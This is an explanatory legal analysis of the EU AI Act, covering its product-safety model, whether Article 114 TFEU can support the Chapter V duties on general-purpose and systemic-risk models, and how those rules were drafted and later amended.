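# The EU AI Act's product-safety legal basis and its duties for general-purpose AI models

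## What the AI Act is and how EU product-safety law works

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public authorities in all 27 Member States directly, without the need for national laws to implement it. It covers the AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, including those of firms based elsewhere. It also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, which under the Code of Practice accompanying the Act include mass-casualty weapons and loss of human control over AI.

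The European Commission, the EU's executive, was not planning a law like the AI Act when it adopted its first AI strategy in 2018. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, gives three reasons it changed its mind: an expert group had pointed to gaps in existing law, civil-society organisations wanted binding rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, agreed on a text in December 2023 and signed it in June 2024. According to Smuha, the EU wanted the law because existing legislation did not fully cover the harm AI could do to health, safety and fundamental rights, and because it feared that Member States would split the European market by each writing their own AI rules.

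In *AI Act*, the European Commission describes the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, under strict conditions. Some other systems face only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level and face no new requirements. General-purpose models fall outside these levels. The 2021 draft did not cover them, and legislators later added Chapter V for them.

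### How a product reaches the EU market

Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". The phrase refers to a specific legal system, which is easiest to understand through a product that contains no software, such as a wooden toy train.

Until the mid-1980s, European lawmakers tried to write the technical details of products into legislation, one product type after another, which was slow. The "New Approach" replaced this method. Under it, legislation sets out essential requirements and technical standards supply the detail, as the industry association Orgalim explains in *FAQs Support document for the NLF*. The law requires that the toy train not choke or poison a child or catch fire easily, while a harmonised standard covers details such as how strong the glue on a wheel must be. A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body (CEN, CENELEC or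 ETSI) writes at the Commission's request.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. A toymaker may use its own methods instead, but it then loses the presumption and must bring in an outside examiner.

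The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the product meets the requirements. Its strictness depends on the product. A toymaker that has followed the standards can do the assessment itself. Because a falling lift can kill people, a company that installs lifts must involve a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a Member State has approved for the task. The manufacturer then compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration that the product complies, and puts the CE mark on it. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval. No public authority checks a self-assessed toy before it is first sold.

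That first sale or supply in the EU is called "placing on the market", and most duties in product law depend on it. From then on the train may circulate in every Member State, and no government may block it by adding its own safety rules on the same points. Once products are on the market, national market surveillance authorities buy and test samples, and can order a manufacturer to fix a product, withdraw it from shops or recall it from people's homes.

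Three EU acts from 2008 and 2019, together called the New Legislative Framework, underlie this sequence. One of them, Decision 768/2008, contains model clauses for legislators to use in new product laws. The European Commission describes it as "a template for future product harmonisation legislation".

A known weakness of this arrangement is that standards take years to develop, which matters more for AI than for simple products such as wooden trains. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports on an October 2026 Commission proposal to reform the standards system. The Commission hopes to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. It also wants clearer rules for "common specifications", which it can adopt itself as a fallback.

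### The same machine for high-risk AI

The legislators copied the product-safety template almost entirely for high-risk AI systems, and said so in the Act's ninth recital (recitals are numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles). An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component, such as software that decides when a lift's doors may close, in a product that already falls under EU product law and requires outside assessment. Or it may be a standalone system used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or border control.

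The AI Act's essential requirements are also general. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, must run a risk-management process, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the organisations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standards are meant to settle how much accuracy is adequate, but they are late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts in progress at a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. By early 2026, only the draft on quality management had been through public consultation, and the others were still working drafts. The two bodies had resorted to skipping a stage of their usual procedure for the six most delayed drafts, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

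Conformity assessment for high-risk AI is closer to a toymaker's self-assessment than to the outside inspection a lift installer needs. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of stand-alone systems in every Annex III category except biometrics do their own assessment, without a notified body. Biometric systems can go through a notified body, which, under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation and then keeps the provider under surveillance. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's own procedure. The CE mark on a tool that ranks job applicants will therefore mean, as it does on a toy train, that the company has checked its own work and vouches for it.

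A system's "intended purpose" is a central concept throughout. It is the use the provider intends, as described in the system's instructions and sales material. This purpose determines whether the system is high-risk, and the provider tests the system against it and against reasonably foreseeable misuse. General-purpose models fit this approach badly, because a model that can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions has no single purpose to test against.

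### Systems and models

The Act therefore regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model of significant generality that developers can integrate into many different systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds a recruitment assistant on another firm's model, the model's developer is responsible for the model under Chapter V, and the company that built the assistant is responsible for it under the high-risk chapter.

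The Act's definitions apply little of the product-safety template to general-purpose models. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces these definitions in full. "Provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" are defined to include general-purpose models, while the definitions of "intended purpose", "putting into service" and "substantial modification" mention only systems. "Conformity assessment" means demonstrating that a high-risk system meets its requirements, and "CE marking" also applies only to systems. "Recall" is defined only for systems and includes disabling the software, although a later article lets the Commission request the recall of a model.

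Chapter V of the AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also keep technical documentation, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. No notified body certifies compliance with these duties, and the models get no CE mark. National authorities are the main supervisors of ordinary products, but they have no power over general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises through its AI Office.

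The rules for general-purpose AI models keep only two features of product law. They apply when a model is placed on the market, and in principle they use harmonised standards. A provider that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply. But the draft standards that Nannini and colleagues list all serve the rules for high-risk systems. In the meantime, providers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their duties.

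### When the parts of the Act apply

EU laws usually enter into force well before anyone has to obey them. For this reason, Data Protection Report, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), avoids "in force" and uses "applicable" for rules that a regulator can enforce. That usage needs care with general-purpose AI models, because the duties in Chapter V applied a year before the Commission could enforce them. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

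| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V duties for newly released general-purpose models; EU governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce Chapter V |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; systems that were generating synthetic content before August 2026 must mark their output |
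| 2 August 2027 | Chapter V duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use |

The parts of the AI Act take effect in an odd order for a product-safety law. In early December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems, which follow the New Legislative Framework most closely, are still a year from applying to anyone, while Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, which borrows least from that framework, is already enforceable.

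### Legal basis, technique and justification

The AI Act is often called an internal-market law, a product-safety law and a consumer-protection law, and each term describes a different aspect of it.

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules in order to improve the internal market. The legislators argue in the third recital that some Member States had begun to explore their own AI rules and that diverging rules would fragment the market. A few provisions on police use of biometrics and crime prediction rest on Article 16, the treaty's data-protection article. How far the EU can rely on Article 114 for laws aimed at preventing disasters depends on a line of court judgments.

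Laws based on Article 114 do not have to use the product-safety method of requirements, standards, assessment, CE marking and market surveillance. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114 but has no CE marks. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and to submit to audits. These duties are much closer to what Chapter V of the AI Act requires of model developers than anything in toy-safety law.

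The Commission also justifies the Act to the public as consumer protection. Its overview says the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", and gives the example of a person who cannot find out why an AI system turned them down for a job or a public benefit. National security is not part of this justification, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

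Still, the AI Act is not a consumer statute in the narrow sense of a law about what traders owe their customers, because its scope extends to "affected persons" in the EU whether or not they have bought anything. A rejected job applicant, for example, is an affected person even though the employer is the customer for the recruitment software. The Act leaves the EU's many consumer laws as they stand. The Commission is working on another, the proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, which it classes as consumer law and which is meant to give consumers the same protection online as offline (EUbusiness, *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online*, 2026).

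Product law has always protected people other than the buyer, such as passengers in a lift or workers using a factory machine. The 2019 regulation on market surveillance lists consumer protection as one of several public interests, alongside health and safety in general, safety at work, the environment and public security. Campaigners still tend to speak of consumers, who are easier to picture. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opens *Towards the EU Product Act*, its recommendations for the coming overhaul of the product rules, by claiming that consumers deserve safe products. A few lines later, it raises concerns about unfair competition for European firms.

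These differences determine what anyone can learn from the European case. If the EU's courts struck down the duties on systemic risk because Article 114 could not support them, that would be a finding about the EU's treaties, with little bearing on a country whose legislature has general powers. If the duties started too late to prevent an accident inside a laboratory, because they apply only once a model is placed on the market and the Act exempts research before that point, the fault would lie in the technique. The case would be evidence about consumer protection as a justification only if the talk of safe products and trusting users had itself shaped which dangers the law covers, or how seriously officials and companies took them. Similarly, if Chapter V worked well, that would not show that an ordinary consumer-protection agency, with powers over unfair trading, could do the same job.

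EU toy-safety law deals with injuries that happen one at a time, to people the authorities can find, from products the manufacturer can recall. A catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or loss of control over AI, has none of these features. Whether the AI Act, which is modelled on this kind of product-safety law, can support duties to prevent such a risk is an open question. The Act's treaty basis alone could defeat those duties, because a court that found Article 114 too narrow would annul them however well they worked.

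## Whether Article 114 can support rules on catastrophic risk

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) limits the EU to the powers that its treaties give it, a rule called conferral. No treaty article mentions artificial intelligence. Article 196 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), on civil protection, comes closest to addressing catastrophes, as it covers "man-made disasters". It lets the EU encourage cooperation between national governments but forbids it to harmonise their laws.

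Legislators used Article 114 instead, which names no subject matter. Marusvić (2025), in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, describes it as a functional power that can reach any topic with a link to the market. Some scholars complain that this allows "competence creep". Article 114 also appeals to legislators because it needs the support of only a qualified majority of national governments, while Article 352, the fallback when no other article provides a power, needs all of them. Governments that lose the vote sometimes challenge the law at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and some of the leading judgments on Article 114 come from such cases.

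### What the Court requires

The Court set out the test in 2000 in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*. A law under Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, and the judges check whether it does. It must help remove obstacles to free movement between Member States or appreciable distortions of competition. The Court held that neither a mere difference between national laws nor an abstract risk that it will hamper trade is enough. If either were, almost any subject would qualify and the judges would have nothing left to review.

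Legislators may act before obstacles to trade exist, provided the obstacles are likely and the law is designed to prevent them. Marusvić points out that they have to explain little. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (C-398/13 P, 2015), a case about the EU's restrictions on trade in seal products, the Court held that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation and the general aims, without saying which countries' rules caused the problem.

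Once a law passes this test, another aim may determine its content. The Court said in *Tobacco Advertising* that legislators may use the market article even when public health is a decisive factor in their choices. Article 114(3) requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, taking account of new scientific findings. Parliament and Council must pursue the same objective. Legislators may therefore write a law because they fear a particular harm, so long as the law also makes trade between Member States easier.

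### From tobacco advertising to roaming charges

The directive in *Tobacco Advertising* banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products across the EU. Germany, which had opposed the directive, argued that it was a health measure in disguise, and the treaty excluded harmonisation for the purpose of protecting health. The Court accepted that an EU rule for the press could be justified, because magazines cross borders and a country that bans tobacco advertisements might keep out magazines from a country that allows them. But the directive also banned advertisements in cinemas and on posters, parasols and ashtrays, and those bans did not make trade in the products concerned easier. The directive also failed to guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely. The Court annulled the whole directive because it could not remove the invalid parts without rewriting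 the rest.

Legislators passed a narrower tobacco advertising ban in 2003, covering the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship. Germany sued again and lost (C-380/03, 2006). Most later challenges have also failed.

In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01, 2002), tobacco companies challenged a directive that capped the tar in a cigarette at 10 milligrams, enlarged the health warnings and banned words such as "light" and "mild". The Court upheld the directive because cigarettes are traded goods, national limits were diverging, and the directive stopped Member States from blocking cigarettes that complied. It also accepted applying the tar limits to cigarettes made in the EU for export, because smugglers might bring them back and undermine the rules there. Two years later, in cases about oral tobacco, the Court confirmed that a measure under the same article may ban the sale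 of a product outright.

*Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016) concerned the next tobacco directive, which among other things required warnings covering 65% of the front and back of a pack. On the same day, the Court rejected Poland's challenge to that directive's ban on menthol cigarettes. The judges cited international guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as evidence that national rules would probably diverge. The guidelines urged governments to restrict flavourings and packaging but left them wide discretion over how, so their rules would foreseeably differ. Evidence that governments have agreed on a shared concern may therefore help show that their laws are likely to diverge.

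The most generous of these judgments is *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010). Mobile operators challenged an EU regulation that capped what they could charge customers for calls made abroad and what they could charge each other. National regulators could do little about wholesale prices set by foreign networks, but the public was angry about its bills. The Court accepted that Member States were likely to respond by capping retail prices, each in its own way, and that this would distort competition. A defence of the rules on catastrophic AI risk would need roughly the same kind of forecast about how governments would react to public pressure.

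### Powers for EU bodies

A separate line of cases concerns whether "approximation" of national laws can include giving powers to an EU institution or agency. In a case decided in 1994 (C-359/92), Germany objected to a clause in the first General Product Safety Directive that let the Commission require Member States to take temporary measures against a product posing a serious and immediate risk. The Court held that general rules may not be enough to keep the market unified, and that harmonisation can include decisions about a specific product.

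In *ENISA* (C-217/04, 2006), the United Kingdom argued that the EU could not use Article 114's predecessor to set up a cybersecurity agency that only gave advice. The Court held that it could, as long as the agency's tasks were closely linked to the laws it helped to apply. The *short selling* case (C-270/12, 2014) went much further. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall, when financial stability was under threat. The Court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, thought Article 114 could not support this. The judges held that it could, in a field that demands technical expertise and a fast response, and under a regulation that set criteria a court could review.

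Chapter V of the AI Act is easier to defend on this point than the short-selling rules were, because its supervisor, the AI Office, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and the EU courts can review the Commission's decisions under the chapter. The short-selling case is still relevant because the Court accepted that Article 114 can support emergency powers against a threat that spreads through a whole financial system, even when no individual buyer has been sold a defective product.

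### Security laws that already rest on the market article

The closest precedent for rules on dangers to life is the Firearms Directive. The EU adopted it in 1991 so that hunters and sport shooters could take their guns across borders that no longer had routine checks. In November 2015, days after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the Commission proposed tightening it, and the 2017 amendment banned some semi-automatic weapons for most civilians. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, asked the Court to annul the amendment. It argued that the real aim was to prevent crime and terrorism, a field in which Article 84 TFEU excludes harmonisation.

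The Court dismissed the action in 2019 (C-482/17). It held that once the EU has validly harmonised a field, it must be able to adapt the law to new circumstances and knowledge, and that public security may be a reason for doing so. The Court also examined the amended directive as a whole rather than the amendment alone. Otherwise, legislators could have repealed the directive and adopted the same text as a new one under Article 114, but could not have made the same change by amendment.

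This helps Chapter V less than it may seem to, because an EU law had regulated an existing trade in guns since 1991, and the AI Act had no such predecessor. The judgment matters more for later amendments to the chapter. If the courts accept Chapter V, or nobody challenges it, legislators could tighten it under the same article after an AI disaster, much as they tightened the gun rules after the Paris attacks.

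Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, which restricts public sales of chemicals that can be used to make bombs at home, deals with a risk closer to mass-casualty weapons. Members of the public can buy hydrogen peroxide above 12% only with a licence, and only in countries that issue licences. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation's purpose is plainly to stop attacks, but it also rests on Article 114, because the chemicals are found in ordinary goods such as hair bleach, fertiliser and pool cleaner, and sellers would otherwise face different restrictions in each country. General-purpose models are similar in that almost everyone who buys access to one has a harmless use for it, though a very small number may not.

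The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is based on Article 114 and uses the New Legislative Framework. It sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to firewalls, and products that comply carry the CE mark. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Legislators were partly concerned about attacks by hostile states, but the law regulates what companies may sell.

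Unlike Chapter V, these laws covered guns, peroxide and routers, which were in circulation and had familiar dangers before the EU acted. National governments had already written rules on them, so it was easy to show that those rules diverged. Governments write fewer laws on dangers that nobody has yet experienced, so the evidence that Article 114 calls for is thinnest for the newest risks.

### National security

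Article 4(2) TEU provides that national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State. Article 2(3) of the AI Act repeats this and excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a system sold to both an army and a hospital stays within the Act. The exclusion does not mention models, so a general-purpose model that a company offers commercially remains under Chapter V even if a defence ministry also uses it.

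A government might argue that preventing AI-assisted terrorism or loss of control is a matter of national security and therefore outside the EU's powers. Two older judgments show where the Court draws that boundary. In 2006 it annulled the EU's decision to approve an agreement under which airlines gave American authorities access to passenger data (C-317/04 and C-318/04), because the transfer served public security and law enforcement and the internal-market article could not support it. Three years later it upheld the Data Retention Directive, which legislators had passed after the Madrid and London bombings to make telecoms companies keep records of calls and internet use (C-301/06). Ireland argued that the directive was about fighting crime, but the Court held that it regulated what the companies did and left police access to the records to other rules.

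The same reasoning has since brought national security measures under EU law when they impose duties on companies. Estonia, for example, requires telecoms operators to get authorisation for network equipment, and its authorities treated Huawei's as a security risk. In an opinion of March 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta concluded that the EU's telecoms code applies to such rules even though their purpose is security (C-354/24, summarised in Cole, 2026, *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services*). She added that the authorities need a specific assessment of the equipment, not just a general suspicion of the manufacturer.

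Chapter V stays within this limit. It requires companies to evaluate and secure the models they supply, and it does not direct intelligence services or control what armies build. The same limit means that no EU internal-market law could cover a model that a Member State developed in secret for its own military, even though such a model could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

### Applying the test to Chapter V

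According to recital 1, the AI Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market through a uniform legal framework, while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 3 contains the forecast that the Court requires, that diverging national AI rules may fragment the market. Marusvić finds this sufficient for the Act as a whole under the *Inuit* standard, and reads the argument as being about preventing obstacles to trade, since no national laws yet existed to distort competition.

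Both recitals, however, are about AI systems. Legislators wrote most of this justification for the 2021 draft, before the law covered general-purpose models, so it fits Chapter V awkwardly. Recital 1 also provides for the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders. The lack of such a guarantee counted against the tobacco advertising ban, but this one also concerns systems, and a recital is not binding on its own. A court would probably accept the drafting anyway, because a regulation applies directly in every Member State and leaves governments little room to add conflicting rules.

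It is harder to say whether national rules on models were likely, but some evidence favours the legislators. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority acted under data protection law, which the EU had already harmonised, so this was not a new national AI rule. It did show that one country might act alone against a general-purpose model and that people there could lose access to the service as a result. In November 2023 the EU and several Member States, including France, Germany and Italy, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration imposes no duties, so it is weaker evidence than the tobacco guidelines, but it records the same kind of shared concern.

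On the other side, no Member State is known to have drafted its own law on catastrophic risk from AI models before the Act. In the same month as the Bletchley meeting, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding EU rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. It is difficult to believe that these countries, the EU's three largest economies, were about to pass binding rules of their own. The best reply, which relies on *Vodafone*, is that governments that resist regulation in calm times tend to legislate quickly, and differently from one another, after a scandal or an accident. Events in the United States give this some support, since California and New York each passed a law on the most capable models in 2025 and the two laws differ. But the Court judges a law on the facts available when it was adopted, which for the Act was June 2024, before either state law passed.

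In the Court's case law, an obstacle to trade is always a difference between national rules, not the danger those rules address. Loss of control over an AI system or an engineered pandemic would do enormous economic damage, but neither is itself an obstacle in this sense. If economic damage were enough, Article 114 would also cover wars and earthquakes. Any defence of Chapter V therefore has to rest on differences between national rules. Legislators made this a little easier by including a significant impact on the EU market in the definition of systemic risk, but a definition cannot create a trade barrier where none exists.

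The case for validity is strongest when it starts with ordinary commerce. Companies in every Member State buy access to general-purpose models and build products on them. If France required one test for biological-weapons capability before release, Italy required another, and Austria banned a model that both had accepted, a Portuguese firm whose product ran on that model could not sell it throughout the EU. The model's developer would have to go through 27 approval procedures or stay out of some countries. A single set of duties prevents this. Protection against catastrophe is then the decisive factor in what the duties contain, as health was in the rules on cigarettes, and Article 114(3) requires a high level of protection.

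The case against using Article 114 would concentrate on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, not on the rest of Chapter V. Documentation for the firms that build on a model clearly helps trade in AI products. An opponent would say that a duty to check whether a model could escape human control does not obviously do so. They would compare it to the ban on tobacco advertising on café ashtrays and call it a safety rule attached to a market law. Article 196 strengthens the objection, because it covers disasters and expressly excludes harmonisation. The tobacco cases show that a genuine market law may still serve an aim covered by such an exclusion, but legislators may not use Article 114 to get round it.

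The Court would probably uphold Chapter V of the AI Act. In *Tobacco Advertising*, it found that banning advertisements on items such as parasols did not help trade between Member States. An AI model, by contrast, can be available in every Member State on the day its developer releases it, and national safety conditions on that release would obstruct trade directly. Since 2000, Member States have also lost many challenges to Article 114 measures because the Court deferred to the legislators' forecast of the market, and few because it misread the market. The argument is weaker for duties less closely tied to a model that someone supplies or might supply in the EU. A general EU licence for AI research, covering laboratories that never sell anything, would be much harder to defend under Article 114.

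Article 16 TFEU, the data-protection article behind the Act's few rules on police use of AI, could not support Chapter V if Article 114 failed to. Marusvić reads the need for a second article as an admission that Article 114 alone cannot balance fundamental rights and product safety. That may be right for police work, where the state uses the AI and there is little market, but it is less relevant to duties on companies that sell models.

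Valid harmonisation also has a drawback for safety, because Member States that consider the EU rules too weak cannot freely add stronger ones. Under Article 114(4) and (5) they may keep existing stricter rules on certain grounds, or introduce new ones based on new scientific evidence, but only with the Commission's approval. New rules must also concern the environment or the working environment and respond to a problem specific to that country. Catastrophic risk from AI would hardly qualify. If Chapter V requires too little of developers, that weakness therefore affects all 27 Member States.

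### Subsidiarity and proportionality

A law with the right treaty basis must also satisfy subsidiarity and proportionality, both set out in Article 5 TEU. Under subsidiarity, the EU should act only where Member States cannot achieve the aim well enough and the EU can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. Proportionality requires that a law go no further than necessary. Neither principle has restrained the EU much in internal-market law. Where legislators face political, economic and technical choices, the Court finds a measure disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

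The subsidiarity case for EU-level rules is stronger for Chapter V than for most of the Act. A school's exam-scoring software affects pupils in one country, whereas the largest models are made by a handful of companies and used across Europe, and a failure could spread before any national regulator had understood it. Having 27 authorities test the same model would also waste the time of scarce experts.

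Opponents have a promising argument on proportionality because legislators adopted Chapter V without a full assessment of its costs. The Commission's impact assessment accompanied the 2021 draft, which did not cover general-purpose models. When the Czech Republic made a similar complaint about the firearms amendment, the Court replied that an impact assessment is not compulsory in every case and that legislators may rely on other information if they have enough of it. For the systemic-risk duties, legislators could cite a fast-growing technical literature and expert advice, although the evidence on loss of control was more contested than the evidence on semi-automatic rifles.

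Measures based on Article 114 must also respect fundamental rights. The Court upheld the legal basis of the Data Retention Directive in 2009, when Ireland challenged it, but annulled the directive in 2014 because it interfered too much with the privacy of practically everyone in Europe (C-293/12). Chapter V doesn't require mass collection of personal data, so a fundamental-rights challenge would more likely come from developers and concern their freedom to do business.

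### Hungary's media case and the ways to challenge Chapter V

Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act could still change the law on Article 114. In July 2024 Hungary asked the Court to annul the Act, which protects editorial independence and media pluralism and is based on the same article. Its arguments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), would need few changes to apply to Chapter V. Hungary argues that the Act's real main aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that it is unclear which obstacles to trade the Act removes, and that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114. It also alleges that the Act interferes with national security and breaches the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality.

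Liberties (2026), a network of civil-liberties groups that prepared observations on the case with academic researchers, described it as pending in January 2026. Cole's survey of May 2026 lists it without a judgment, and the Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. It may never rule, because the Hungarian government that brought the case has left office and the new one could withdraw it. In June 2026 the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said he would ask the European Parliament to drop its lawsuit over EU money for Hungary, another dispute from the previous government's time (Reuters, *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*, 2026).

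A ruling for Hungary would not automatically invalidate Chapter V, because Hungary can point to Article 167 TFEU, which excludes harmonisation in the field of culture, and because newspapers and broadcasters are far more national than AI models. Opponents of the systemic-risk duties would gain a strong new precedent if the Court held that the media law failed because its main purpose was democratic and not economic, but they would gain very little if it held only that the law intruded on culture. A ruling against Hungary would confirm that Article 114 can support laws with aims well beyond trade.

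Member States can no longer challenge the AI Act directly. The deadline, two months from its publication on 12 July 2024 plus short extensions, passed in early October 2024. Marusvić's November 2025 article describes the doubts about the legal basis as a scholarly debate and mentions no court case against the Act. The Act can still be challenged indirectly if a national court asks the Court of Justice whether it is valid, as English courts did with earlier EU laws in *Vodafone* and *Philip Morris*. A company can also appeal against a Commission decision and argue that the rule behind it is invalid.

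The second route suits Chapter V because only the Commission enforces it. Amazon has already tried this route against the Digital Services Act, which also rests on Article 114. It contested the Commission's decision to designate its store as a very large online platform, arguing that the articles imposing extra duties on such platforms were unlawful, mainly because they infringed its fundamental rights. Cole reports that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected the claim in November 2025. A model developer could bring the same kind of action after being classified or fined, and add Article 114 to its arguments. If it won, the damage to the rest of the Act could be limited because, unlike the tobacco advertising ban, the Act keeps its systemic-risk duties in separate articles. The Court could strike these out without rewriting the other rules.

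## How rules on general-purpose models entered the Act and fared in the 2026 amendments

The rules for general-purpose models have their own chapter, Chapter V, because legislators added them late to a draft that was not structured to include them. Between December 2022 and December 2023, EU governments and the European Parliament put forward four approaches to these models, and the fourth became law. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement against model providers.

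### The intended-purpose problem

In the Commission's 2021 draft, a system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk and shaped the requirements it had to meet. The provider of a high-risk system had to train it on data that represented the people it would be used on, make it accurate enough for its purpose, and test it against measures chosen in advance for that purpose.

This approach did not work for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had offered to developers since 2020. Customers used it to write advertisements, summarise reports and produce code. OpenAI did not offer it for recruitment, credit scoring or any other use in Annex III, so it was not high-risk, and the draft required nothing of OpenAI. A recital only encouraged suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the firms they supplied.

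The duties fell instead on whoever used the model for a specific purpose. Suppose a small company in Lisbon had used GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking job applicants. It would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to check the training data for bias, though it could not have obtained that data. OpenAI, which had the data, would have had no duty to check it. Product law can usually regulate a finished product without regulating its raw materials, because a manufacturer can test the steel it buys. A company that rents access to a model can test the model's answers, but it cannot inspect how the developer made the model.

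The draft did not cover some dangers. A person who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen is not using it for any purpose its developer intended, and no category in Annex III covers the request. Providers had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only of systems whose intended purpose already made them high-risk. The draft also left out loss of control over a very capable model, a danger that does not depend on the model's purpose.

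Governments first considered leaving such systems out. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, drafted a compromise that exempted them unless someone put them to a use the Act covered. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was already lobbying for the opposite. France took over the chair in January 2022, and by May it had given national officials a definition of general-purpose systems and a set of requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In November 2023, however, France led the opposition to rules on models.

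### The Council's Article 4b

The French draft developed into the Council of the European Union's *General approach* (2022), which all the governments agreed on. Its Article 4b applied the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as one, or as a component of one. GPT-3 would have qualified, because a customer could build a recruitment tool on it. Because general-purpose systems had no specific intended purpose, the text treated each mention of one in the requirements as a reference to a possible high-risk use.

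This put duties on the company that had the training data, but it also meant one model might have to be accurate enough for recruitment, border control and exam scoring. The governments accepted that the requirements would not fit without changes. They gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adapt them through an implementing act, a detailed rule it adopts under the supervision of national representatives. Providers would have assessed their own compliance, without a notified body.

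Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and did so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system, and a provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. It is hard to say how far this exception would have weakened Article 4b. Any company could have added such an exclusion to its terms of use, but the developer of a chatbot with millions of users could hardly have claimed to expect no misuse.

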